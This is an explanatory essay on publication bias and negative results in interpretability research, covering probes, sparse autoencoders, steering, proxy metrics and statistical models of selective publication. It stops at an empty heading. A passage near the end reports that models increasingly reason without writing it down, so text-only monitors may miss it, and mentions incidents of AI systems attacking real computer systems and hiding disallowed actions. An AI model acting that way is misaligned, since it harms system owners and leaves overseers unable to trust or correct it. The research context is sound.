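# Publication bias and negative results in interpretability research

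## Interpretability tools and how their results are published

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their outputs, mainly by examining the networks' internal states. They build tools to do this, such as one that might flag when a language model is processing a request for help with a crime. Outsiders learn which tools work mostly from what researchers write up. Publication bias occurs when a study's chance of being published depends on its result. When the bias is strong, failed attempts go unreported and a tool seems more effective in published work than it is in practice. It is hard to judge whether interpretability research has this problem without knowing what the tools do, how researchers score them and where the scores are published.

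### Linear probes

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and converts the result back into text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Each layer produces one list for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) starts with four models in which each list holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

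A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. A standard fitting procedure then finds one weight for each number in the list. For a new prompt with activations $x$, the probe's score is

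$$w \cdot x + b,$$

a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the prompt counts as harmful.

Probes cost little to run because they use activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the company's use of such probes in its Gemini models. A second language model could judge every request instead, but this can double the running cost if the second model is as capable as the first. This alternative serves as the baseline, the simpler or established method that a new tool must beat to be worth its cost. The team's best probes classified requests about as well as prompted Gemini models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

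Tsatsos used a different baseline, classifiers given only the text, because harmful prompts tend to contain alarming words and a probe might only be detecting those words. The probes were trained on 450 prompts from XSTest, a test set in which the same words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts ("How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?"). The comparison used the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0. The probes for the four models reached 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt held out of training, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73.

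Tsatsos then tested the same probes on prompts that other people had written using a different method. Such out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data, usually give a better indication of how a tool will perform in use. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier, and for one model the difference could not be distinguished from chance. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set. The AUC doesn't reflect this drop because it depends only on the order of the scores. If Tsatsos had stopped testing after XSTest, every number in the paper would have been correct, but readers would have overestimated the probes.

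### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled, so researchers wanted a method that would list a model's concepts without being told what to look for. Examining individual neurons, each a single number in one of the lists, was the natural first step, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and of cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap a little, and the network can tolerate the interference because only a few concepts are present at once.

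A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small second network, trained without labels to rewrite activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. The units are its latents, and the hope is that each will stand for one understandable concept. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the usual form. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of latent values $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

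$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are what training adjusts. In the simplest version the function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, so that a latent is either off or on to some degree. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space that belongs to one latent, and the columns together form the autoencoder's dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

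$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers actually want to limit the number of active latents, called L0, but a count changes in jumps, so the penalty uses the sum of the latents' sizes, which training can reduce smoothly. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest latents.

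Google DeepMind trained one such autoencoder on GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It had 131,072 latents, about 60 of which were active at a time. To detect harmful requests with an autoencoder, a researcher would read the texts that activate each latent most strongly, looking for a latent that activates only on harmful requests. The autoencoder may not have one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which autoencoders trained on general text lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had them. Even if a promising latent turns up, someone still has to work out what it represents. That difficulty is part of the background to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a newer tool that turns activations directly into text.

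### Steering

Probes and autoencoders don't change the model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. For example, information about harm may be present at a layer without affecting the answer. Researchers can check for a causal connection by steering. They change the model's activations while it runs, typically by adding a vector, and observe the effect on the output. For harmful requests, the vector could be the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If adding it makes the model refuse to give a soup recipe, the vector's direction has some influence on refusal.

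A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder. In GPT-2 XL, earlier researchers had produced angry text by adding the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". Google DeepMind found a single latent for anger that worked better than the whole vector. The team measured both how often the completions contained angry words and how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, since strong enough steering will break any model. The approach worked less well for a vector that made the model talk about weddings. Keeping only the latents that a person judged relevant gave a clearly worse result than the original vector.

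Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a procedure at OpenAI that uses the two tools in sequence. It first picks out the latents whose activity changed most after a harmful round of training. To test whether these latents cause the bad behaviour, it then steers the model with each of them and has another model grade the outputs.

### Scoring a tool without an answer key

Harmful prompts come with labels, so anyone can count a probe's mistakes. For a sparse autoencoder there is nothing to count against, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Researchers fall back on proxy metrics, convenient scores used in place of usefulness. Reconstruction error and L0 are two of them. A third, loss recovered, takes some explaining. The researcher replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting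 the next token. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for autoencoders, defines the score as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss when the activations are set to zero. In the GPT-2 XL example the loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06, and zeroing the activations pushed it above 10. Taking 10 for $H_0$, the score is 6.94/7.12, or about 97.5%.

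That nearly perfect score is measured on a generous scale. Zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison, and Google DeepMind's own researchers doubted that the score was much use for deep models. Expressing the loss in terms of training compute gives a different impression. Sharkey and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million latents that, when inserted into GPT-4, raised the loss to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *SAEBench* calls the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy "necessary but not sufficient" as a test.

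None of these scores measures whether a latent is understandable. Researchers used to judge that by having people read examples, and many now use language models. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the usual method, in which one model is given texts that activate a latent and describes what they share, and another uses that description to try to predict where the latent will be active in new text. Google DeepMind's team found this useful but suspected that it favours latents that respond to one particular word, which are the easiest to describe and seldom the most interesting.

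Proxies can also be wrong. Chanin audited six of the quality scores in the *SAEBench* suite and found that two failed at their standard settings. At one setting, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin checked some of the scores more directly with a method from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known components. The known components provide a correct answer to compare against, but the activations only imitate those of a language model, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to a real one.

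An easier safeguard is a control, a test in which a sound method should find nothing. Google DeepMind's researchers replaced an autoencoder's dictionary with random vectors and confirmed that the reconstructions became very poor. If the random dictionary had done almost as well, the learned dictionary's good score would have meant little.

Many papers also rely on chosen examples, so readers depend heavily on the author not to select only those that support the claim. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can find plausible meanings for arbitrary directions in activation space, and that annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts they saw. Sharkey and colleagues also note that researchers tend to pick tasks that are simple to study, and that papers usually present only the final explanation of a mechanism and leave out the hypotheses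 that failed.

Interpretability tools can also be tested on downstream tasks, which can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability. For example, a tool for detecting harmful requests can be scored on how many it catches and compared with a baseline. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison with baselines on real tasks as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, but in 2025 they found that such tests were still relatively uncommon. An author who gets a disappointing result on one measure can therefore often turn to another.

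### Where results appear

The main peer-reviewed outlets in machine learning are conferences. Several reviewers, usually anonymous, assess each paper, and the leading conferences reject most submissions. Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to the conferences, take shorter and less finished papers and review them more lightly. A few journals work similarly to the conferences but have no yearly deadline.

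Most papers circulate as preprints long before peer review is over, and many preprints never receive a journal's decision. Moderators of the public preprint servers screen submissions but do not check that the results are right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, came out as a preprint in January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

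The large AI companies also publish on their own sites, where publication doesn't depend on outside reviewers. Anthropic's interpretability team posts collections of short notes, some on points the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". The team asks readers of both *Circuits Updates* (2024) and the June 2026 edition to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. OpenAI started an alignment research blog with a similar purpose. In its first post, *Hello World*, OpenAI promises technical soundness and "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published".

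Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the field's conversation takes place, are less formal than these. Readers vote and comment after a post is published, so any review comes late and depends on who is interested. Some posts take little work. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports about 20 hours of experiments done for an application to a research programme. The low threshold also makes it easier to publish failures. *Not Explaining GPT-2 Small Forward Passes* reports a failed replication of a method for tracing a model's computations, and was posted some time after the project ended. Its author recalls first hearing about sparse autoencoders at a party. Much of the knowledge about which methods disappoint presumably also spreads through private conversation, which leaves no record for later researchers to search.

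Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first progress update, which included the anger and wedding experiments, on the Alignment Forum in April 2024. The team modelled the update on Anthropic's notes and described its contents, a mixture of early findings, replications and negative results, as work that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". One replication concerned dead latents, which are autoencoder units that stop activating during training and so contribute nothing. In January 2024, Anthropic had suggested reviving them with an extra loss term called "ghost grads". DeepMind's researchers found that this typically did worse than their existing method of periodically resetting the dead units. Multiplying the new term by the fraction of latents that were dead made the two methods about equal, and the researchers saw no compelling reason to switch.

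Another note described an attempt to work around the lack of ground truth by training autoencoders on toy networks whose workings were known in advance. One kind of toy network was too easy because autoencoders usually recovered its components perfectly without the special techniques that real models require. The other kind consisted of small programs compiled into network weights. The team could not compress these networks enough to resemble a language model without the risk of altering the programs. The researchers gave up on the compression scheme and wrote up the attempt "to help avoid wasted effort".

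Neither note would have made a strong conference paper. The ghost-grads result mattered mainly to the few groups then training autoencoders, and it reached them about three months after the original suggestion, faster than conference review would normally allow. But no independent reviewer had checked either the suggestion or the replication, and the team told readers to expect errors in the update. The team later published its 2025 report of negative results on sparse autoencoders in the same series.

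## What counts as a negative result

### Definitions

In statistics, a negative result is one that fails to reject the null hypothesis, which is usually that some effect is absent. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, adapt this to papers that propose or test a method. For them, a result is negative if the experiments cannot reject the "usual null hypothesis" that the method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. They mostly mean new methods that fail to beat the best existing ones, but they also count established methods that turn out worse than expected. One of their examples is the discovery that tiny changes to an image can make a good image classifier get it wrong.

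These definitions suit a probe for harmful requests, because anyone can score its predictions. They are harder to apply to much other interpretability work. For example, the claim that a certain neuron responds to song titles is a description, and there may be no rival method to compare it with. Few interpretability papers state a null hypothesis, so it is often unclear what outcome would have counted as failure.

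*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is an exception. It measures how often a claim about a circuit, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour, changes when a researcher swaps one defensible analysis for another. The researchers decided in advance that the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) had to lie above 20% to support their thesis. The claim changed in 73.2% of pairs, with an interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. Because the threshold was already fixed, a figure of 15% would clearly have been a negative result.

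Predictive performance is also only one reason to want a tool. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini were useful because they needed little compute, not because they were more accurate. A strict reading of the definition would make this a negative result, which is plainly wrong. Karl and colleagues note that many papers weigh efficiency or interpretability alongside accuracy, but their definition leaves those out.

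*Negative Results in Computer Vision* (Borji, 2017) more loosely defines a result as negative when the outcome is not what researchers expected or a hypothesis does not hold. A similar definition works for interpretability, where a negative result is a finding that a method did not do what people expected or claimed it would do. Someone must have made the claim, even if only informally, and the method must have been able to pass the test.

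### Four kinds of failure

The clearest negative result is a method performing worse than a baseline. In Google DeepMind's 2025 report on sparse autoencoders, probes built on autoencoder latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent on unfamiliar data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares the same two types of probe on a range of other data sets. A method can perform fairly well and still do worse than the baseline, so a paper that omits the baseline can present the same numbers as a success.

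A tool can also pass a test that it ought to fail. Pixel attribution methods highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that one popular class of these methods was insensitive to whether the network had been trained. An untrained network has learned nothing, so highlights that look the same with and without training can't show what the network learned.

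Sometimes a published finding does not replicate. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, plans its rhymes. When the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, and steering changed the rhyme only when the researchers applied it there. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same kind of planning in four much smaller open models, using cross-layer transcoders, which were developed from sparse autoencoders. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Steering again worked at only one position, but it was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, where steering can change the next word directly without any plan.

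Finally, an explanation can turn out to be wrong when tested on new data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) read the sentences in one dataset that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model. The sentences suggested that the neuron encoded something to do with song titles. The same neuron seemed to encode something else in a second dataset, and something different again in a third, which was drawn from books.

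Failed replications need some care, because a finding can hold in the setting where it was discovered but not in others. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, re-examined a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The original study had traced the model's choice between "Apple" and "Google" to a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Ortu and colleagues had said that each model completed every prompt correctly when the false statement was absent, but the new team found that GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After the team filtered the data properly, the main findings held on both original models, but the heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B.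 This negative result concerns how far the finding extends, and calling it a failed replication would wrongly suggest that the original measurements were mistaken.

Jacopin's study is partly like this too. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiment, because it requires access to Claude's internals and Anthropic's transcoder. Jacopin calls the study a stress test of how far the finding generalises.

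### Inconclusive and abandoned work

Borji distinguishes a negative result from "no result", which comes from incomplete or faulty work, such as a study with too few participants or no control condition. Karl and colleagues' definition blurs this distinction. An experiment on ten prompts will almost never reject the null hypothesis, so under their definition nearly any method can produce a negative result if the test is small enough. However, they say elsewhere that a negative result has value only if the experiment could discriminate well enough to support a confident conclusion.

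An earlier version of Jacopin's study included an inconclusive experiment. Jacopin steered the model at the line break and let it write the whole next line, using one prompt and 20 lines per condition. With so few lines, the experiment could not have distinguished an effect on fewer than 40% of them from no effect. Jacopin then reran it with more prompts and 8,640 lines in total, which made the failure to change the rhyme informative.

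An abandoned project is a separate case because it doesn't test the claim. For example, Google DeepMind's abandoned work on compiled programs is not evidence about whether autoencoders work, since the team never obtained the networks it wanted to test them on. Other projects stop because a researcher changes jobs or loses interest. These are not failures of the tool, but some researchers presumably stop because early results look poor, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which happened.

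### What a failure can mean

Suppose a detector built from a sparse autoencoder misses most harmful requests. Autoencoders may be unsound for this purpose because their latents don't correspond to anything the model uses. Or this autoencoder may be badly built or tuned, the task may not suit it, or the test may be too weak to detect a benefit that exists. Karl and colleagues consider the objection that poor tuning, the wrong type of problem or a bug could explain any failure. They reply that positive results are open to the same doubts, since a small improvement may depend on one lucky setting or hand-picked data. This is a fair argument about what to publish, but someone deciding whether to give up on autoencoders still needs to know which explanation is right, and that usually takes another experiment.

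Tuning is the easiest to check, by repeating the test over a range of settings. In one of Jacopin's comparisons, a transcoder appeared to have no effect on the next word, changing its probability by less than one in a million. After Jacopin corrected the rule for choosing which latents to steer with, the same transcoder raised the probability by about 0.9. If Jacopin had stopped at the first attempt, he would have reported a convincing but spurious negative result. A failure that persists across all reasonable settings, including those the tool's developers recommend, is much harder to blame on tuning.

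A researcher can test whether the task is at fault by checking that the model shows the behavior at all. Jacopin's models never rhymed when given bare prompts, but the rate rose to 78% after suitable priming, so a search for rhyme planning on the bare prompts would have failed even with a perfect tool. For the harmful-request detector, an ordinary linear probe provides a similar check. If the probe succeeds on the same activations, the information is there and the autoencoder has failed to make it available.

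Unsoundness is harder to establish. One approach is to test the tool under favorable conditions on a problem with a known answer, such as the artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench*. If a well-tuned autoencoder can't recover components that researchers put there themselves, the method is suspect. Another approach is to repeat the search with a method that doesn't use the doubtful component. Jacopin had chosen latents by the words they promote, so a plan stored in some other form could have been missed. Jacopin therefore used activation patching, which needs no transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme, and copied the activations at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed reliably enough for the test, the rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines,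 compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The patching experiment makes it much less likely that Jacopin missed a plan only because of the transcoders. It doesn't explain why the small models differ from Claude. Other researchers have reported that planning gets stronger as models grow, and Jacopin's single consumer graphics card could not run models large enough to check. An earlier version of the paper stated as a finding that the small models improvise their rhymes. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed the verdict on planning to "not recovered" and avoided the word "refuted".

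Tests can be weak for reasons other than size. Researchers often judge whether a component matters by disabling it and watching the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites work by McGrath and colleagues showing that other components, normally dormant, can take over when one is disabled. The output then barely changes, so a component that matters looks unimportant. Researchers can guard against this by first running the test on a component already known to matter.

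Researchers may agree on the observations and still disagree about what failed. The BERT finding is usually taken as a warning to check explanations on more than one data set. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) partly blames the practice of looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most, which it considers unreliable on any data. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov and colleagues, warned that patching a chosen direction in activation space can produce illusory explanations. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends the method and faults the definition of an illusion used to test it. It argues that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that illusions in this sense are almost inevitable in real networks.

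The largest disagreement of this sort concerns individual neurons. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1, and observations like this helped persuade the field that it needed sparse autoencoders. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, instead blames the network's architecture and weak interpretability tools. Cammarata reports that improving the architecture, while keeping the model's size and training data the same, makes 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is the right kind of experiment because it changes one suspected cause and holds the others fixed. Cammarata presents the broader conclusion as a working hypothesis.

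### "No difference found" and "no difference"

Suppose a new detector and a baseline each receive 100 harmful requests, a different set for each, and each catches 80. The observed difference is zero. When both catch a proportion $p$ of $n$ requests, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a new detector and a baseline each catch 80 of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their detection rates runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points. The new detector could be much better than the baseline or much worse, and 100 requests are too few to tell. With 10,000 requests each and 8,000 caught, the interval shrinks to about −1.1 to +1.1 points. If the new detector would need a five-point advantage to justify its cost, only the larger experiment shows that it doesn't have one, even though both found a difference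 of zero.

The width of an interval also depends on which observations the researcher treats as independent. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports averages over pairs of language models. For one average of −0.9, the interval runs from −2.5 to 0.7 if each pair counts as a separate observation. But the same model appears in several pairs, and an interval that allows for this runs from −4.7 to 2.4. The paper uses the wider kind of interval throughout. Here it includes an improvement of 2 on the paper's scale, which the narrower interval would rule out.

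A good negative report states how small an effect it could have detected. Anthropic had found that injecting latents for a planned word made Claude end its line with that word in 70% of cases. Jacopin's steering experiments at the line break, done on small models, had a smallest detectable rate between 1.3% and 6.1% of lines, depending on the model and transcoder. Their negative result is strong evidence against anything like a 70% effect in these models with these tools, but it can't exclude an effect on one line in a hundred.

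### Hard cases

When a method performs as well as its baseline but requires more resources, whether the result is negative depends on the claim. The result is positive if the claim was that autoencoder latents carry enough information to detect harmful requests. For the claim that people should use autoencoders to detect these requests, it is negative, provided the confidence interval for the difference in performance is narrow. Authors can often choose between the two claims after seeing the numbers, and the weaker one lets them report a positive result. The method might still have another benefit, such as finding concepts that nobody thought to label, but this is a separate claim and needs its own test.

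A tool may also fail at its intended task but help with another. Jacopin's steering at the line break did nothing useful to the rhyme, but with one transcoder it made the injected word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, which could be useful for controlling how a line begins. This is best recorded as a negative result for rhymes and a positive one for first words. Reporting only the success and presenting it as the original aim would be misleading, a practice Borji discusses as HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). A use discovered by accident needs a new test, because a researcher who looks at enough outcomes will find one that improved by chance.

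Even the choice of what to count can turn a failure into a success. By Jacopin's preregistered measure, steering with that transcoder raised the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720, which looks like a small effect. But many of those lines ended on the injected word itself, and when Jacopin excluded every line containing that word, steering lowered the count from 20 to zero. Jacopin labelled the recount exploratory and published the results under all six counting rules.

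The last case is a laboratory that changes direction without publishing an experiment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models are thinking. Several of the reasons for the change are unrelated to whether the old programme succeeded. Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss more. The team has also had to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

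Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. This is informative because the team has more experience of the problem than almost anyone. But it is a judgement about a whole research programme, with no stated test that the programme failed, so it isn't a negative result in the sense used here. A team's decision to drop or keep a method doesn't establish whether the method works either, since the team may drop a working method for something more urgent or persist for years with one that doesn't work.

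Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. It appeared in the same series as the team's negative results on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder experiments are negative results that readers can examine whatever they think of the pivot. A tally of failures should include the experiments but not the announcement, because counting both may count the same evidence twice.

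## What publication bias is and how it distorts a literature

A count of published failures is hard to interpret without some idea of how many failures went unpublished. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition from a 1959 article by Theodore Sterling, under which publication bias occurs when a study's chance of publication depends on its result. An author may never write the paper or a journal may reject it, but readers see the same skewed selection either way.

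*The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the most extreme case of publication bias. Under the usual statistical standard, about 5% of tests of an effect that doesn't exist come out positive by chance. If journals printed only these results and the other 95% stayed in researchers' file drawers, every published finding would be false, even though nobody had altered any data.

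### Problems that look similar

Publication bias arises when whole studies go unpublished because of their results. Suppose many teams test detectors for harmful requests, and the teams whose detectors do worse than the baseline never write a paper. The literature will be biased even if every published paper is complete, honest and based on a strong baseline.

Selective reporting happens within a published study. For example, a team might test its detector on six data sets and report only the two where it beat other methods. This could happen even if every project in a field led to a paper. Readers can sometimes notice it, such as when a paper describes six data sets and gives results for two, but they have nothing to check when a study is never written up.

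HARKing, or inventing the hypothesis after seeing the result, doesn't require hiding any numbers. The team could publish all six results and claim that it had always expected to win on those two data sets because their prompts were short. Readers wouldn't know that the hypothesis came from the same results that seem to confirm it.

A weak baseline exaggerates a tool's value even if every study is published in full. Finding the missing studies wouldn't correct this, since they probably used the same weak baseline. Someone has to rerun the comparison with a stronger baseline.

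Honest errors such as bugs can lower a detector's score as easily as raise it, so they would partly cancel out in a complete literature. Publication bias stops them from cancelling, because a team whose bug lowered the score thinks the detector failed and publishes nothing. Some errors, such as data leakage, also favour the new tool from the start. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training and makes the task too easy. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) lists leakage among the common faults in scientific uses of machine learning and cites a compilation by Kapoor and Narayanan of problems in 294 articles from 17 fields.

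All of these problems raise the share of positive results, so a high share doesn't show which of them is at work.

### How selection inflates the published effect

Suppose that many teams independently compare the same tool with the same baseline, and that the tool's true advantage is $\mu$ on the AUC scale. The measured advantage $X$ varies from team to team with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02, because the teams use different test prompts and training runs. Teams publish only if they measure an advantage above a cut-off $c$ of 0.02. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the published ones follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below the cut-off removed. With $a = (c-\mu)/\sigma$, the share of studies published and their average result are

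$$P(X>c) = 1-\Phi(a), \qquad E[X \mid X>c] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of $a$. For a tool with no advantage, $a$ is 1, the height is 0.242 and the area to the right is 0.159. About 16 studies in 100 therefore appear, and their average advantage is $0.02 \times 0.242/0.159$, or about 0.031.

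| True advantage | Published, per 100 studies | Mean published advantage | Studies run for every 10 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 7 | 0.029 | 150 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.031 | 63 |
| +0.01 | 31 | 0.033 | 32 |

A reader of the published papers would estimate the advantage at about 0.03 whether the tool was better than the baseline, equal to it or worse. Averaging ten published results barely helps to distinguish these cases, because the average has a standard error of about 0.003 and its expected value differs by only 0.004 between the best case and the worst. Knowing the number of attempts would help far more. Learning that 63 teams had tried the tool and ten had published would be strong evidence against both a real advantage of 0.01 and a real disadvantage of the same size.

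Larger tests reduce the problem. If the choice of test prompts were the only source of variation, using 16 times as many prompts would cut the standard deviation to 0.005. Only about three in 100,000 studies of a useless tool would then pass the cut-off. But only about 2% of studies of a tool that really was 0.01 better would pass, so the cut-off would now mostly hide a small but real improvement.

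Since small studies vary more, selection inflates their published results more, and this can leave a visible trace. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, looked for it in research that uses machine learning to detect brain disorders. Accuracy should rise or stay level as a data set grows, but the published accuracies fell. The researchers modelled the accuracy from a data set of size $n$ as

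$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative, so that accuracy climbs towards a limit $A$. The error $w_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. It includes an upward push from overfitting, which here means tuning a model until it suits one particular test set. As in the example above, teams publish only results above a threshold.

Fitting this model to the published accuracies gave a limit of 0.88 for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, 0.73 for schizophrenia and 0.87 for autism. Saidi and colleagues compared these limits with later large studies, which reached 0.91 for Alzheimer's and 0.80 for schizophrenia, both within the 95% confidence intervals of the estimates. For autism, the large study reached only 0.75, below the interval's lower bound of 0.80, so even the corrected estimate may have been too high. The method also has trouble separating overfitting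 from publication bias, since both shrink as sample size increases. Small studies may differ in other ways, for instance by recruiting patients with clearer symptoms.

### Estimating how many failures are missing

If readers know roughly how often successes and failures reach publication, they can work backwards. Suppose the literature on a tool contains ten successes and two failures, and that researchers publish 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Then they ran about $10/0.9 \approx 11$ successful studies and $2/0.2 = 10$ unsuccessful ones. The success rate falls from 83% of published studies to 53% of all studies. For $s$ published successes and $f$ published failures, with publication rates $p_s$ and $p_f$, the rate among all studies is

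$$\frac{s/p_s}{s/p_s+f/p_f} = \frac{s}{s+f\,(p_s/p_f)}.$$

Only the ratio of the two publication rates matters. If researchers published 45% of successes and 10% of failures, the answer would still be 53%. Keeping the rate for successes at 90% and changing the other one moves it a long way:

| Share of failures published | Estimated failures | Success rate among all studies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 83% |
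| 45% | 4 | 71% |
| 20% | 10 | 53% |
| 10% | 20 | 36% |
| 5% | 40 | 22% |

Estimates of the real rates can differ this much even where good records exist. Drug companies register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, so researchers can compare the registered antidepressant trials with those published in journals. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites another analysis with rates of 98% for positive trials and 48% for negative ones. For the ten successes and two failures above, the first pair of rates implies a true success rate of 39% and the second implies 71%. Part of the gap may come from how each analysis counts negative trials reworded as positive. The 2008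 analysis found five of these in journals, and counting them would raise the share of negative trials published from 13% to 33%.

The calculation is also unreliable when few failures have been published. One more published failure would lower the 53% to 43%, and one fewer would raise it to 69%. If no failures are published, the formula gives a success rate of 100% regardless of the publication rates, even though ten failures would all go unpublished about 11% of the time if each had a 20% chance of publication. The success rate also isn't the probability that the tool works, since 16% of studies of a useless tool counted as successes in the earlier example.

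Rosenthal proposed a different calculation, of how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* describes how researchers applied it to parapsychology. They calculated that it would take 2,414 unpublished studies to cancel the overall result of one collection of experiments, and argued that the field was too small to have run that many. The article cites Scargle's objection that such calculations wrongly assume the unpublished studies have an average effect of zero. Selective publication removes the high results from this group, so the average of the rest tends to be negative. In the example of the useless tool above, the unpublished studies show an average disadvantage of 0.006, so it takes fewer of them to cancel the published successes than if their average were zero.

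### How false claims become accepted

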